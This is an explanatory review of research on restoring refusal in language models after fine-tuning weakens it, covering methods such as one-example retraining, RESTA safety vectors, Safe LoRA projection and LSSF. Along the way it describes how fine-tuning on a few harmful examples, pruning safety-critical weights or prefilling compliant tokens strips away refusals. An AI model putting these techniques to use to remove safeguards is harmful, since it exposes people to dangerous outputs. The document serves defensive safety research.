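# Does finer localization of safety in a language model's weights make restoration more reliable?

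## How fine-tuning weakens refusal, and what it means to restore it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one short piece, or token, at a time. Developers usually train a chat model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud, and call the result an aligned model. Companies, researchers and hobbyists often fine-tune this model, which means training it further on their own examples, to make it better at tasks such as answering medical questions or writing code. Fine-tuning can weaken the refusals even when nobody intends it to. Safety restoration means changing the fine-tuned model so that it again refuses harmful requests while keeping what it learned from fine-tuning.

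Many restoration methods edit the model's weights directly. They differ in granularity, the size of the unit that an edit selects. Some change the whole model, while others change a few layers or scattered individual weights. The finer methods depend on localization, the search for the parts of a model that a behavior depends on. If refusal depends on a small part, repairing only that part should restore refusal and leave everything else unchanged. Many methods rely on this assumption, but the evidence for it is mixed.

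### Weights, layers and LoRA

The numbers inside a model are its weights, also known as parameters. There are billions of them, in rectangular tables (matrices). A very small one could look like this:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\0&1&0\\1&0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix turns three input numbers into three output numbers, one per row. For the input (1, 2, 1), the first row gives 2·1 + 0·2 + 1·1 = 3, and the whole output is (3, 2, 4). A neuron corresponds to one row of a matrix or, in some methods, one column. A weight is a single entry, such as the 3 in the bottom corner.

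A real model has a few dozen layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that many of these studies use, has 32. Each layer passes a hidden state to the next, which is a list of a few thousand numbers for every token. Each layer also contains several large matrices. Some belong to attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, so that the processing of "it" can draw on an earlier noun. Others belong to a feed-forward block, which transforms the numbers at each position separately. A circuit is a connected set of heads and feed-forward blocks that together produce a behavior.

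Fine-tuning nudges the weights, step by step, so that the answers in the training examples become more probable. The difference between the weights after and before is the update, $\Delta W$. Full fine-tuning may change all nine numbers in the small matrix. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes $W$ and trains two thin matrices, whose product is the update:

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0.1\\0\\0.2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.1&0.1\\0&0&0\\0&0.2&0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

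Training now sets six numbers instead of nine. The saving is large at realistic sizes. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA at rank 16 (thin matrices 16 numbers wide) trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Such methods typically train less than 1% of a model's weights, as Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*.

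LoRA also limits the directions in which an update can move the output. The update above can move it only along (1, 0, 2), whatever the input. For the input (1, 2, 1), the output moves from (3, 2, 4) to (3.3, 2, 4.6). A rank-16 update has 16 such directions, which span a low-rank subspace, a small set of directions in which the matrix can change.

### How refusal weakens

The problem became widely known in 2023. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. GPT-4 then rated the models' answers to new harmful requests from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than 20 cents and raised the share of its answers with the worst rating from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples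 and to 80.3% with fifty.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusal, though less. After one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, the share of responses given the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama.

The best current measurement of how fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusal comes from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least ten percentage points. That proportion depends heavily on the choice of datasets. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA versions of the seven models in the main experiment, while GSM8K, a set of school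 mathematics problems, did so in only one model, OLMo-2-13B.

The training method and the amount of data also matter. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. Full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples raised the ASR from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, it was 2.4% after training on 100 examples and 44.8% after training on 5,000, so LoRA seems to delay the damage more than prevent it. Cao and colleagues' results fit this reading, since the same model answered 34% to 59% of harmful requests after their LoRA runs on 1,600 instruction-style examples.

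Fine-tuning on harmless data does not always weaken refusal. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened the safety of Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Cao and colleagues found that the model kept refusing after such training. Differences in training settings or test prompts probably explain the conflict. Harmless training can even improve safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that LoRA training on GSM8K reduced a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate of harmful answers to their safety prompts from 27% to 8.5%.

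### What survives the damage

Qi and colleagues suggested two reasons why fine-tuning on harmless data might weaken refusal. The model might forget its safety training, or training for helpfulness might conflict with it. The difference matters for repair because if the model no longer distinguishes internally between harmful and harmless requests, it has to be taught to do so again. If it still makes the distinction but no longer refuses as a result, the repair has to reconnect the distinction to refusal, and a small edit looks much more promising.

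Researchers test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and labels the prompt harmful if the sum exceeds a threshold. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained probes on six clean models. They then fine-tuned the models on 100 harmful examples, which took refusal almost to zero, and applied the old probes unchanged. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and got values between 0.750 and 0.995. The probes still tended to score harmful prompts higher, but their old thresholds were less reliable. In 49 of 72 combinations of model, layer and training run, the probe with its old threshold classified at most 60% of prompts correctly, largely because the scores had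 shifted.

The evidence is clearer for harmless fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues read the hidden state at the last token of the request and found an AUROC of at least 0.9987 in all 138 versions, including one that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. The change appeared a few tokens later, at the end of the fixed text that hands the turn to the assistant, where the model computes the first token of its answer. There, versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 38% of the original separation between the two groups of scores, compared with 87% in versions that still refused. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that the information also survived in three models trained on 300 harmful examples, with values above 0.97 in the late layers. However, the paper retrained the probes on each damaged model, so its result shows that the information is present but not whether it has kept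 its original form.

How reassuring this is depends on what the probes detect. Cao and colleagues drew their harmful and harmless requests from different collections, so their probes may partly detect which collection a request came from. On requests from other sources, AUROC was only 0.83 to 0.96, even in the undamaged models. Lee and colleagues avoided that problem by drawing both kinds of request from one collection, but a classifier using only word frequencies still reached 0.834 to 0.846, above the low end of the probes' range.

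Their comparison with base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no safety training, is more informative. In three base models, newly trained probes separated the same prompts at 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 in the aligned models built from them. Most of the separation therefore comes from the original training on text. Its survival after fine-tuning shows only that the model still has the information refusal needs, not that the safety training survived. The probes also don't show that the model uses this information.

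Behavioral evidence supports the same conclusion. When Guo and colleagues made damaged Llama models begin every answer with a refusal phrase, without changing any weights, the ASR fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. As few as ten safety examples also restored refusal. The first result is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model that has already apologized may go on to refuse any request.

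### From the whole model down to a single weight

The small LoRA update above shows what edits of different granularity would do.

- An edit to the whole model may change every weight in every matrix.
- An edit in a low-rank subspace works on directions. It could remove the push along (1, 0, 2), which would undo all four changed entries at once.
- An edit to a layer resets or retrains the matrices of that layer.
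- An edit to a neuron puts back one row, for instance the third, from (1, 0.2, 3.2) to (1, 0, 3).
- An edit to a single weight puts back one entry.
- An edit to a circuit selects heads and feed-forward blocks, possibly in distant layers, for the behavior they produce together.

The order is only rough. A low-rank edit can change nearly every entry of a matrix even though it is limited to very few directions, and a circuit can contain far more weights than a neuron.

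Small edits should disturb the fine-tuned task less, because they leave most of the update in place. They take little compute to apply and little space to store, although finding the right weights to edit takes some work. An engineer can also list and examine a thousand changed weights, which is impractical with eight billion.

Early support came from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. For each weight in two Llama-2 chat models, they separately estimated how much removing it would affect refusals and ordinary answers. They then deleted weights that mattered for refusals but much less for ordinary answers. Deleting under 3% of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter model raised the ASR close to 100%, while average accuracy on six standard tasks fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. A safety region is a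 set of weights, neurons or layers that a method identifies as responsible for safe behavior.

The experiment shows that refusal fails when those weights are deleted, but it doesn't show whether correcting the same weights after fine-tuning would be enough to restore refusal.

There are also direct reasons to doubt that finer localization makes restoration more reliable. Some weights serve both safety and utility (performance on harmless work). When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights with the highest safety scores, without first excluding those needed for ordinary answers, accuracy dropped to about 35%. Refusal may also be redundant, with several routes through the network leading to it or around it, so editing one leaves the others unchanged. The location of the damage may also shift, as it did when Lee and colleagues froze a band of layers and the damage appeared in higher layers.

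### Four tests of reliable restoration

A high refusal rate on one benchmark is thus a poor guide to whether a repair worked. A reliable restoration has to pass four tests:

1. Refusal returns across different models and after fine-tuning on different datasets.
2. Utility stays, both on the fine-tuned task and in general ability.
3. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, does not rise.
4. The result survives re-attack, meaning further training or tampering that tries to remove safety again. The hardest version is an adaptive attack, by someone who knows how the repair works.

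It makes sense to report the utility score before fine-tuning, after it and after the repair, because comparing only the last two would miss the loss caused by fine-tuning. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, full fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0%. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of utility as mild, but 13.6 points is a lot. A repair that leaves the score at 55% has done no further harm, but the model is still much worse than it was before fine-tuning.

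Over-refusal needs its own test because a model can pass a test on harmful prompts by refusing nearly everything. After one repair that Lee and colleagues tried, the model refused 98% of harmful prompts but also 66% of harmless ones. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts both too little and too much refusal as drift from the original safety behavior.

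### Why safety measures disagree

Even the first test depends on how a study measures safety. Some studies count refusals, often by searching each answer for phrases such as "I cannot". Others use a classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard, to judge whether the answer is unsafe. Many answers are neither refusals nor harmful, so a model that refuses 30% of harmful prompts may answer fewer than 70% of them unsafely. Lee and colleagues compared the two measures on 91,090 answers to harmful prompts and found 9,653 disagreements, roughly one in ten. In 8,917 of these, the answer contained no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe. In the other 736, the answer contained a refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it unsafe. A typical answer in the larger group repeats a request to steal a company's data and then says this would be illegal, which doesn't help the user but isn't counted as a refusal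 by a phrase search.

Cao and colleagues label such answers separately, as deflection. Without a separate label, the same repair can look like a failure by its refusal rate and a success by its rate of unsafe output. Harmful answers can even become rarer while compliance with harmful requests rises, as happened when Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a small Llama model on Alpaca.

Incoherent answers can also be miscounted as harmful. After training on multiple-choice questions, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in the same study often replied to safety prompts with a single letter, and Llama Guard rated many of those replies unsafe. The measured harm rate was 48.7%, but much of that reflected a loss of coherence. Results also depend on the choice of prompts. After GSM8K training, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on one benchmark and less safe on another.

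Measuring over-refusal requires a different tool from measuring harmful content. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses Llama Guard for harmful content but a phrase search for over-refusal, because Llama Guard usually understated over-refusal in the paper's fine-tuned models. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a judge designed for harmful prompts agreed only moderately with human readers about false refusals (a kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), while a judge written to detect false refusals reached 0.81.

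Figures from different studies are hard to compare, even when they share a name. For example, two studies report an attack success rate, but Wei and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the answer lacks a refusal phrase, while Guo and colleagues use another language model to classify the answer as safe or unsafe.

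## Restoring safety by changing the whole model

The simplest repairs skip localization and can change any weight the method can reach. If they work, searching for a safety region is worthwhile only if it improves something else, such as utility or resistance to re-attack. The three main versions retrain the model on a few refusals, add a ready-made correction to its weights, or compute a weight update that makes harmful text less probable and has little effect on ordinary text.

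### Retraining on one example

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, restored safety in fine-tuned models by training them on a single example, which paired a question about bypassing security checks with a one-line refusal. Training each model for ten epochs (passes over the data) took a minute or two of GPU time.

Choosing the example took more work. The candidates were 256 harmful requests in 11 categories, with refusals that the original Llama-2-7B-Chat had generated. Zhang and colleagues chose among them by bi-level optimization, which nests one optimization problem inside another. The inner problem fine-tunes the damaged model $\theta^*$ on a selection $w$ of candidates, which gives a repaired model $\theta(w)$. The outer problem looks for the selection with the lowest score:

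$$\min_{w}\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{harm}}}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta(w)}\big)}_{\text{harmful requests}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{task}}}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta^*}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta(w)}\big)}_{\text{task requests}} + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far one model's predictions are from another's. A good selection therefore makes the repaired model answer harmful requests as the original aligned model $\theta_0$ would and task requests as the fine-tuned model would. The last term only stabilizes the search.

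The choice of example makes some difference. On a Llama-2 model with an attack success rate (ASR) of 95.2%, three general examples brought the rate down to between 0.0% and 0.3%. Examples about one kind of harm left the rate between 0.6% (illegal activity) and 16.4% (malware).

The main results cover three open models that Zhang and colleagues had trained on 100 harmful examples. They measured ASR on 330 harmful prompts.

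| Model | Original ASR | After harmful training | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The rates after repair were almost the same when the models had trained on 1,000 harmful examples. The repair also worked when the harmful data included the repair question with a harmful answer. Scores on database queries, school mathematics and dialogue summaries changed by at most 0.3 points. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 96.4% to 0.0%, although OpenAI's fine-tuning service required at least ten examples.

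All three models in the table ended with a lower ASR than they had before any fine-tuning, so the repair made them more cautious than they were originally, Mistral especially. Zhang and colleagues ran no over-refusal benchmark, so it is unknown whether Mistral became too cautious. In a related experiment, they applied the correction directly at adjustable strength. Above 1.2 times the normal strength, the model refused harmless requests so often that its task score fell quickly.

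They also don't specify which weights they trained. Full fine-tuning seems likely, because their equations update all of the model's parameters and they don't mention using LoRA for the repair.

One-example repair did much worse in a test by another group. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the group's own method. The group fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each of three harmful datasets and measured how often the resulting models answered a separate set of harmful prompts safely. After repair, the rate was 100% for the model trained on 100 examples from the first dataset, 67% for the one trained on 500 from the second, and 13% for the one trained on 1,000 from the third. Without repair, the rates were between 10% and 18%. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the rates after repair were 36%, 53% and 2%.

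The number of harmful examples can't be the whole explanation, since Zhang and colleagues brought the same Llama model to an ASR of zero after 1,000 harmful examples. The content of the datasets and the training settings also differed, and researchers may spend less effort tuning a rival method. Even so, a provider doesn't know what kind of damage a customer's data will do, and a repair whose results range from 13% to 100% across three datasets isn't reliable enough to apply without knowing that.

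The repair mostly preserved utility in this test. In eleven of twelve combinations of model and training data, it lowered the task score by at most one point. In the twelfth, a Llama model trained only on harmless database queries dropped from 81% to 19%, though this may be an outlier.

### A few examples after harmless fine-tuning

When the fine-tuning data are harmless, a few safety examples seem to be enough to restore refusal. Guo and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on 100 Alpaca examples, then lowered the ASR to 0% in both with ten safety examples. After fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

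Guo and colleagues report utility only for the larger repair, in models that they had first given extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 refusals. When the damage came from LoRA, scores on three general tests changed by between −0.7 and +2.0 points. When it came from full fine-tuning, MMLU rose slightly in every model, but in the models trained on about 10,000 refusals, BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, fell by 10.6 points for Llama and 13.0 for Qwen. Guo and colleagues treat the BoolQ loss as an exception and describe the changes overall as minimal. But a loss this large in both model families looks more like a real side effect of the repair, at least for models that had already seen thousands of refusals.

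Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples had already cut the MMLU score of one of these Llama models from 63.1% to 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on a four-choice test. After the repair, the score was 28.1%. Guo and colleagues didn't test over-refusal either.

### Adding a safety vector

Retraining has to be repeated for every fine-tuned model. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) proposed RESTA, a method that computes a correction once and adds it to any model fine-tuned from the same original.

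The correction is a safety vector, the difference between the weights of a safe model and an unsafe one. The obvious unsafe model would be the version from before safety training, but that version is usually less helpful as well, so the difference would mix safety with helpfulness. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead took the aligned model and trained a copy of it on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. They then subtracted:

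$$\delta_{\text{safe}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{unsafe}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + \gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

The scaling factor $\gamma$ sets the strength of the repair. If a weight is 0.80 in the aligned model and 0.50 in the unsafe copy, its entry in the safety vector is 0.30. If fine-tuning has moved that weight to 0.65, adding the whole vector ($\gamma=1$) gives 0.95.

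This is higher than the original 0.80, and it may or may not be right. The method assumes that fine-tuning makes a useful change for the task and also subtracts some multiple $\lambda$ of the safety vector. The drop from 0.80 to 0.65 fits many combinations of the two, including these:

| Useful task change | Safety lost ($\lambda$) | Ideal repaired weight | Right value of $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
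| +0.15 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| −0.15 | 0 | 0.65 | 0 |

In the last case, the weight changed only because the task required it, so adding the vector would undo what the model had learned. RESTA can't distinguish these cases and uses the same $\gamma$ for every weight. A low value leaves some of the damage in place, while a high value overwrites useful changes.

With $\gamma=0.5$, the method restored much of the safety that Llama-2-7B-Chat lost after harmless training in three languages, code and mathematics. After LoRA training, it cut the average share of unsafe answers from 33.6% to 13.2%, compared with 2.2% in the original model. After full fine-tuning, it cut the share from 22.2% to 4.7%. No task score dropped by more than about 1.2 points. The 100 questions used to build the safety vector came from the same benchmark as these test questions, which inflates the result.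 However, unsafe answers also fell by about two-thirds or more on three other benchmarks.

Choosing the strength became harder in later work. *EnchTable* (2025) warns that a large safety vector may interfere with the task update, because the two come from separate training runs, and proposes scaling the vector to limit this. *SafeMERGE* (2025) replicated RESTA with different harmful data, because the original set was unavailable, and had to search over factors from 0.1 to 0.5.

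Li and colleagues applied RESTA at a range of strengths to two models: a malicious user's model, trained on harmful data, and an innocent user's model, trained on harmless dialogue summaries. From the weakest setting to the strongest, safe answers from the first model rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, while the summary score of the second fell from 50.4% to 6.3%. If the same strength had to be used for every model, making the first fairly safe would leave the second hardly able to summarize dialogue.

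RESTA's addition step reached 97.8% safe answers, with a summary score of 46.3%, when Li and colleagues replaced the safety vector with a correction they had trained on a series of increasingly damaged models, so the addition step may not be the main problem. A vector from a single unsafe copy may describe only one way a model can become unsafe.

### Curvature-aware restoration

A more careful repair would spare the weights that the task depends on most. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, tried to do this without first marking out a safety region. Their method uses the loss, which is high when a model finds a text improbable. It raises the loss on a "forget set" of harmful material and keeps the loss on a "retain set" of fine-tuning examples almost unchanged:

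$$\max_\theta L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\le L_{\text{retain}}(\theta_{\text{tuned}})+0.1$$

The gradient of the forget loss gives the direction in which that loss rises fastest. The curvature of the retain loss, a matrix $H_{\text{retain}}$, describes how quickly ordinary performance suffers as the weights move in each direction. The method combines them:

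$$\Delta\theta = H_{\text{retain}}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{forget}}$$

Suppose a model has only two weights, the gradient is (1, 1), and the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second. Dividing the gradient by the curvature gives a step of (0.1, 2), which mostly moves the second weight, the one that hardly affects the task. This raises the forget loss by about 0.1 + 2 = 2.1 and the retain loss by about ½(10·0.1² + 0.5·2²) = 1.05. Moving both weights by 1.05 would raise the forget loss by the same amount but the retain loss by about 5.8.

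A real model has far too many weights for anyone to compute this matrix, so Bach and colleagues approximate it:

1. They take small trial steps on batches of fine-tuning data and harmful prompts, and record how the gradient changes. About ten such records are enough for L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that estimates the effect of the inverse matrix without ever building it.
2. They compute the gradient of the forget loss on 50 other harmful prompts and use the estimate to turn it into a step.
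3. They scale the step, apply it, and shrink the weights slightly to prevent overcorrection.
4. They repeat the process three times, at about seven minutes a round on one GPU.

The pseudocode gives the step the opposite sign from the equation, so anyone reproducing the method should check its direction. "Whole model" is a loose description, because Bach and colleagues changed only the LoRA matrices in the attention heads. They limited the change to those matrices to keep the calculation manageable, not because of their role in safety.

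The method reduced harmful answers in three models that had been fine-tuned with LoRA on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions. The share of harmful answers to 382 prompts fell from 25.5% to 3.0% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 24.7% to 1.5% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 21.4% to 0.0% in Llama-2-7B. Before fine-tuning, the shares were 1.4%, 0.0% and 0.0%. The repair raised the loss on Dolly by 0.1 to 0.2, a small part of the reduction fine-tuning had achieved. The repaired models were still easy to steer into harmful answers. When given the first four tokens of a compliant answer, Llama-3.1-8B continued harmfully in 63.0% of cases, compared with 78.4% before the repair and 47.4% in the original model.

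Bach and colleagues attribute their success to the shape of the loss landscape, the surface that shows how the loss changes as the weights change. They varied the weights of a Llama 3 model along two directions, before and after fine-tuning, and compared the curvature of the two surfaces. The difference was 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general data. With LoRA, it was 12.79% and 71.98%. Across six models, the correlation between the losses on individual examples before and after fine-tuning was 0.77 to 0.995 for harmful content, and at most 0.55 for general data and the Dolly task. They conclude that fine-tuning leaves the safety mechanisms structurally intact.

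That conclusion goes too far. In Qwen2.5-7B the correlation for harmful content was 0.994, yet the share of harmful answers had risen from zero to 24.7%, so the correlation can't be a very direct measure of refusal. This may be because the loss covers only the requests, since Bach and colleagues describe the harmful set as a list of instructions and mention no answers to them. If so, a stable value means that the model assigns the requests about the same probability as before, which is little evidence of how it will respond. The surfaces also show only two directions out of billions.

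The repair may also work partly by undoing the fine-tuning. As the repair progressed in Qwen, the correlation between the model's losses on Dolly and those of the original model rose from 0.014 to about 0.46. Bach and colleagues call this functional recovery, but the model had been fine-tuned on Dolly, so the repair was moving it back toward its behavior before fine-tuning on that same task. The GSM8K score also returned close to the original 76.4%, rising from 60.2% after fine-tuning to 75.1% after repair. Users would welcome the better mathematics, but they might lose some of the new behavior they wanted from fine-tuning.

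### What success without localization implies

A developer can restore refusal without knowing where in the model it is, at least after harmless fine-tuning. Finer localization is therefore justified only if it helps in harder cases, such as when a model was trained on harmful data or when a broad correction would damage its performance on some tasks.

Restoring safety by training the whole model doesn't show that safety is spread throughout it. Training can change every weight even when only a few of those changes produce its effect, and Zhang and colleagues found that the gradient from their refusal example lies mostly in a small number of directions. A test would repeat the same repair with most of the model frozen, then again training only a randomly chosen part of the same size as the part left unfrozen. None of these studies did this. Their results are equally consistent with a small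 safety region that training finds on its own and with a model in which many different changes would restore refusal.

The studies also barely address two of the four tests of reliable restoration. None used an over-refusal benchmark, and none fine-tuned a repaired model again to see whether refusal lasted. The developer of an open model needs a lasting repair, because anyone who downloads the weights can keep training them. A company that hosts its own models could accept a short-lived repair, because it can run a one-minute correction after every round of fine-tuning.

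## Restoring safety within a low-rank subspace

RESTA adds its whole safety vector at one strength, so it can overwrite weights that the task depends on. A more selective repair would change each weight matrix only along the few directions that matter for refusal. Researchers have looked for those directions in the difference between an aligned model and its base model, in a model's activations on harmful prompts, and in the fine-tuning update.

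### Splitting a matrix into directions

The main tool is singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any matrix into simple parts, each with one input direction, one output direction and a size. Suppose fine-tuning changed a two-by-two matrix by this update:

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}}_{\sigma_1=4}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\sigma_2=2}$$

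The first part turns the input (1, 1) into (4, 4), which is four times as long, and the second turns (1, −1) into (2, −2), which is twice as long. These two inputs are the singular directions, and the factors 4 and 2 are the singular values. The squares of the matrix's four entries add up to 20, and so do the squares of the singular values (16 + 4). Researchers call this total the energy of the matrix. The first direction holds 16 of the 20, or 80%.

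Projection keeps only the part of a matrix that lies along chosen directions. To project the update onto (1, 1), multiply it by a matrix $P$:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad P\,\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Subtracting this result from the update removes the direction instead. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has up to 4,096 singular directions, and a low-rank method selects some of them.

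### Projecting the update onto an alignment subspace

An early method of this kind, by Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, needs no data and no training. For each matrix, it subtracts the weights of the base model from those of the chat model, which gives an alignment matrix $V$. The idea is that $V$ contains the directions in which alignment training moved the model, and that an update is dangerous when it points elsewhere. The method projects the update onto the directions in $V$:

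$$\hat C = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top,\qquad \Delta W \leftarrow \hat C\,\Delta W \;\text{ if }\; \cos(\Delta W,\hat C\,\Delta W)<\tau$$

The cosine measures how closely the direction of the projected update matches that of the original, with 1 meaning the directions are identical. Only matrices with a cosine below the threshold $\tau$ change.

If $V$ is square and invertible, the formula makes $\hat C$ the identity matrix, and the projection changes nothing. The matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapted in Llama-2-7B-Chat are square, and a difference between two trained matrices, such as $V$, is usually invertible. Yet after training on 100 harmful examples, this version reduced the harmful score to 1.18 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 4.66 without repair. Either $V$ was not invertible in practice, or rounding errors in the inverse affected the result.

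Hsu and colleagues mostly used a faster approximation, $C = VV^\top/\lVert V\rVert_F$, where $\lVert V\rVert_F$ is the square root of the energy of $V$. It multiplies the update along each singular direction of $V$ by the squared singular value divided by $\lVert V\rVert_F$, so it is not a true projection. If $V$ had singular values of 0.4 and 0.2, the update would keep 36% of its size along the first direction and 9% along the second. The approximation therefore shrinks the whole update, but shrinks it least in the directions where alignment changed the model most.

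With this version, the ASR of the harmfully trained Llama 2 fell from 95.8% to 3.0%, the same as in the original model. However, the repair covered every adapted matrix and the model had learned nothing worth keeping, so removing the entire update would have worked as well.

Training on a mixture of 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples is a better test. Repairing seven of the 64 adapted matrices in Llama 2 lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 45.5% to 8.8% and the summary score from 50.7% to 49.8%. In Llama-3-8B, Hsu and colleagues had to repair about 35% of the matrices, and the ASR fell from 20.6% to 10.3%. Adding ten safety examples to the training data worked about as well, with ASRs of 10.3% for Llama 2 and 8.5% for Llama 3. Repair by projection clearly outperformed the added safety examples only after training on 50,000 Alpaca examples, when the ASR was 6.7% with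 projection and 80% with the safety examples.

Shrinking the update accounts for much of the repair, but the choice of directions clearly contributes. Lee and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with a close variant of Safe LoRA, whose projection left only 8% to 17% of the update's size. As a control, they shrank each update by the same amount without changing its direction. They tried both on models from two ordinary harmful training runs, one longer and covering more matrices than the other. After the longer run, projection restored refusal to between 88% and 96%, and shrinking alone to between 48% and 78%. After the shorter run, the ranges were 80% to 94% for projection and 28% to 70% for shrinking alone.

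### Adding a correction along a few directions

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, start from the same kind of safety vector as RESTA, with an unsafe copy trained on 500 harmful answers. They assume that this vector mixes a safety correction with a component that harms general ability, and that the correction lies in a small subspace. To find it, they follow these steps:

1. They run 128 harmful prompts and their refusals through the aligned model and record the outputs of each weight matrix.
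2. They rescale these outputs and use SVD to find the directions in which they vary most.
3. They keep the first $r$ directions, project the safety vector onto them, and add the result to the fine-tuned model. An extra weighting strengthens the largest directions.

The number $r$ differs from matrix to matrix. Zhou and colleagues choose it with a measure they call safety singular value entropy. It first computes the share of the energy in each direction, $p_i$, and then adds up the entropy of the first $r$ directions:

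$$p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2},\qquad H_r=-\sum_{i=1}^{r}p_i\log p_i,\qquad \text{keep the smallest } r \text{ with } \frac{H_r}{H_n}>\eta$$

Here $n$ is the total number of directions and $\eta$ is a threshold. For singular values of 4 and 2, the energy shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy terms are 0.18 and 0.32. The first direction has 80% of the energy but only 36% of the entropy. The entropy rule therefore tends to keep more small directions than an energy rule with the same threshold.

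Zhou and colleagues trained two models with LoRA to sort news articles (AG's News) and questions (Yahoo Answers) by topic, then compared their repair with RESTA. Each cell shows the refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts, followed by task accuracy.

| Model and task | No repair | RESTA | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, news | 9% / 91% | 99% / 92% | 100% / 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, news | 4% / 86% | 51% / 69% | 100% / 85% |
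| Qwen2.5-7B, questions | 20% / 68% | 94% / 63% | 100% / 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, questions | 4% / 63% | 33% / 25% | 100% / 64% |

RESTA and LSSF both add a safety vector, but only LSSF restricts it to a subspace, which makes the comparison useful. The restriction made almost no difference for Qwen on news. It seems to have made a very large difference for Llama, but RESTA's results there are suspiciously poor. Bhardwaj and colleagues had used RESTA to restore much of Llama 2's safety with little loss of task performance, so the vector or its strength may have been wrong for this model. LSSF also has more settings to tune. The subspace probably helps, but we can't tell how much from this comparison.

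The calculation also doesn't justify the name "safety subspace". It uses only harmful prompts, so it finds the directions in which the outputs vary most on such prompts. Many of these directions may be just as active on ordinary text, and the procedure does nothing to exclude those that are.

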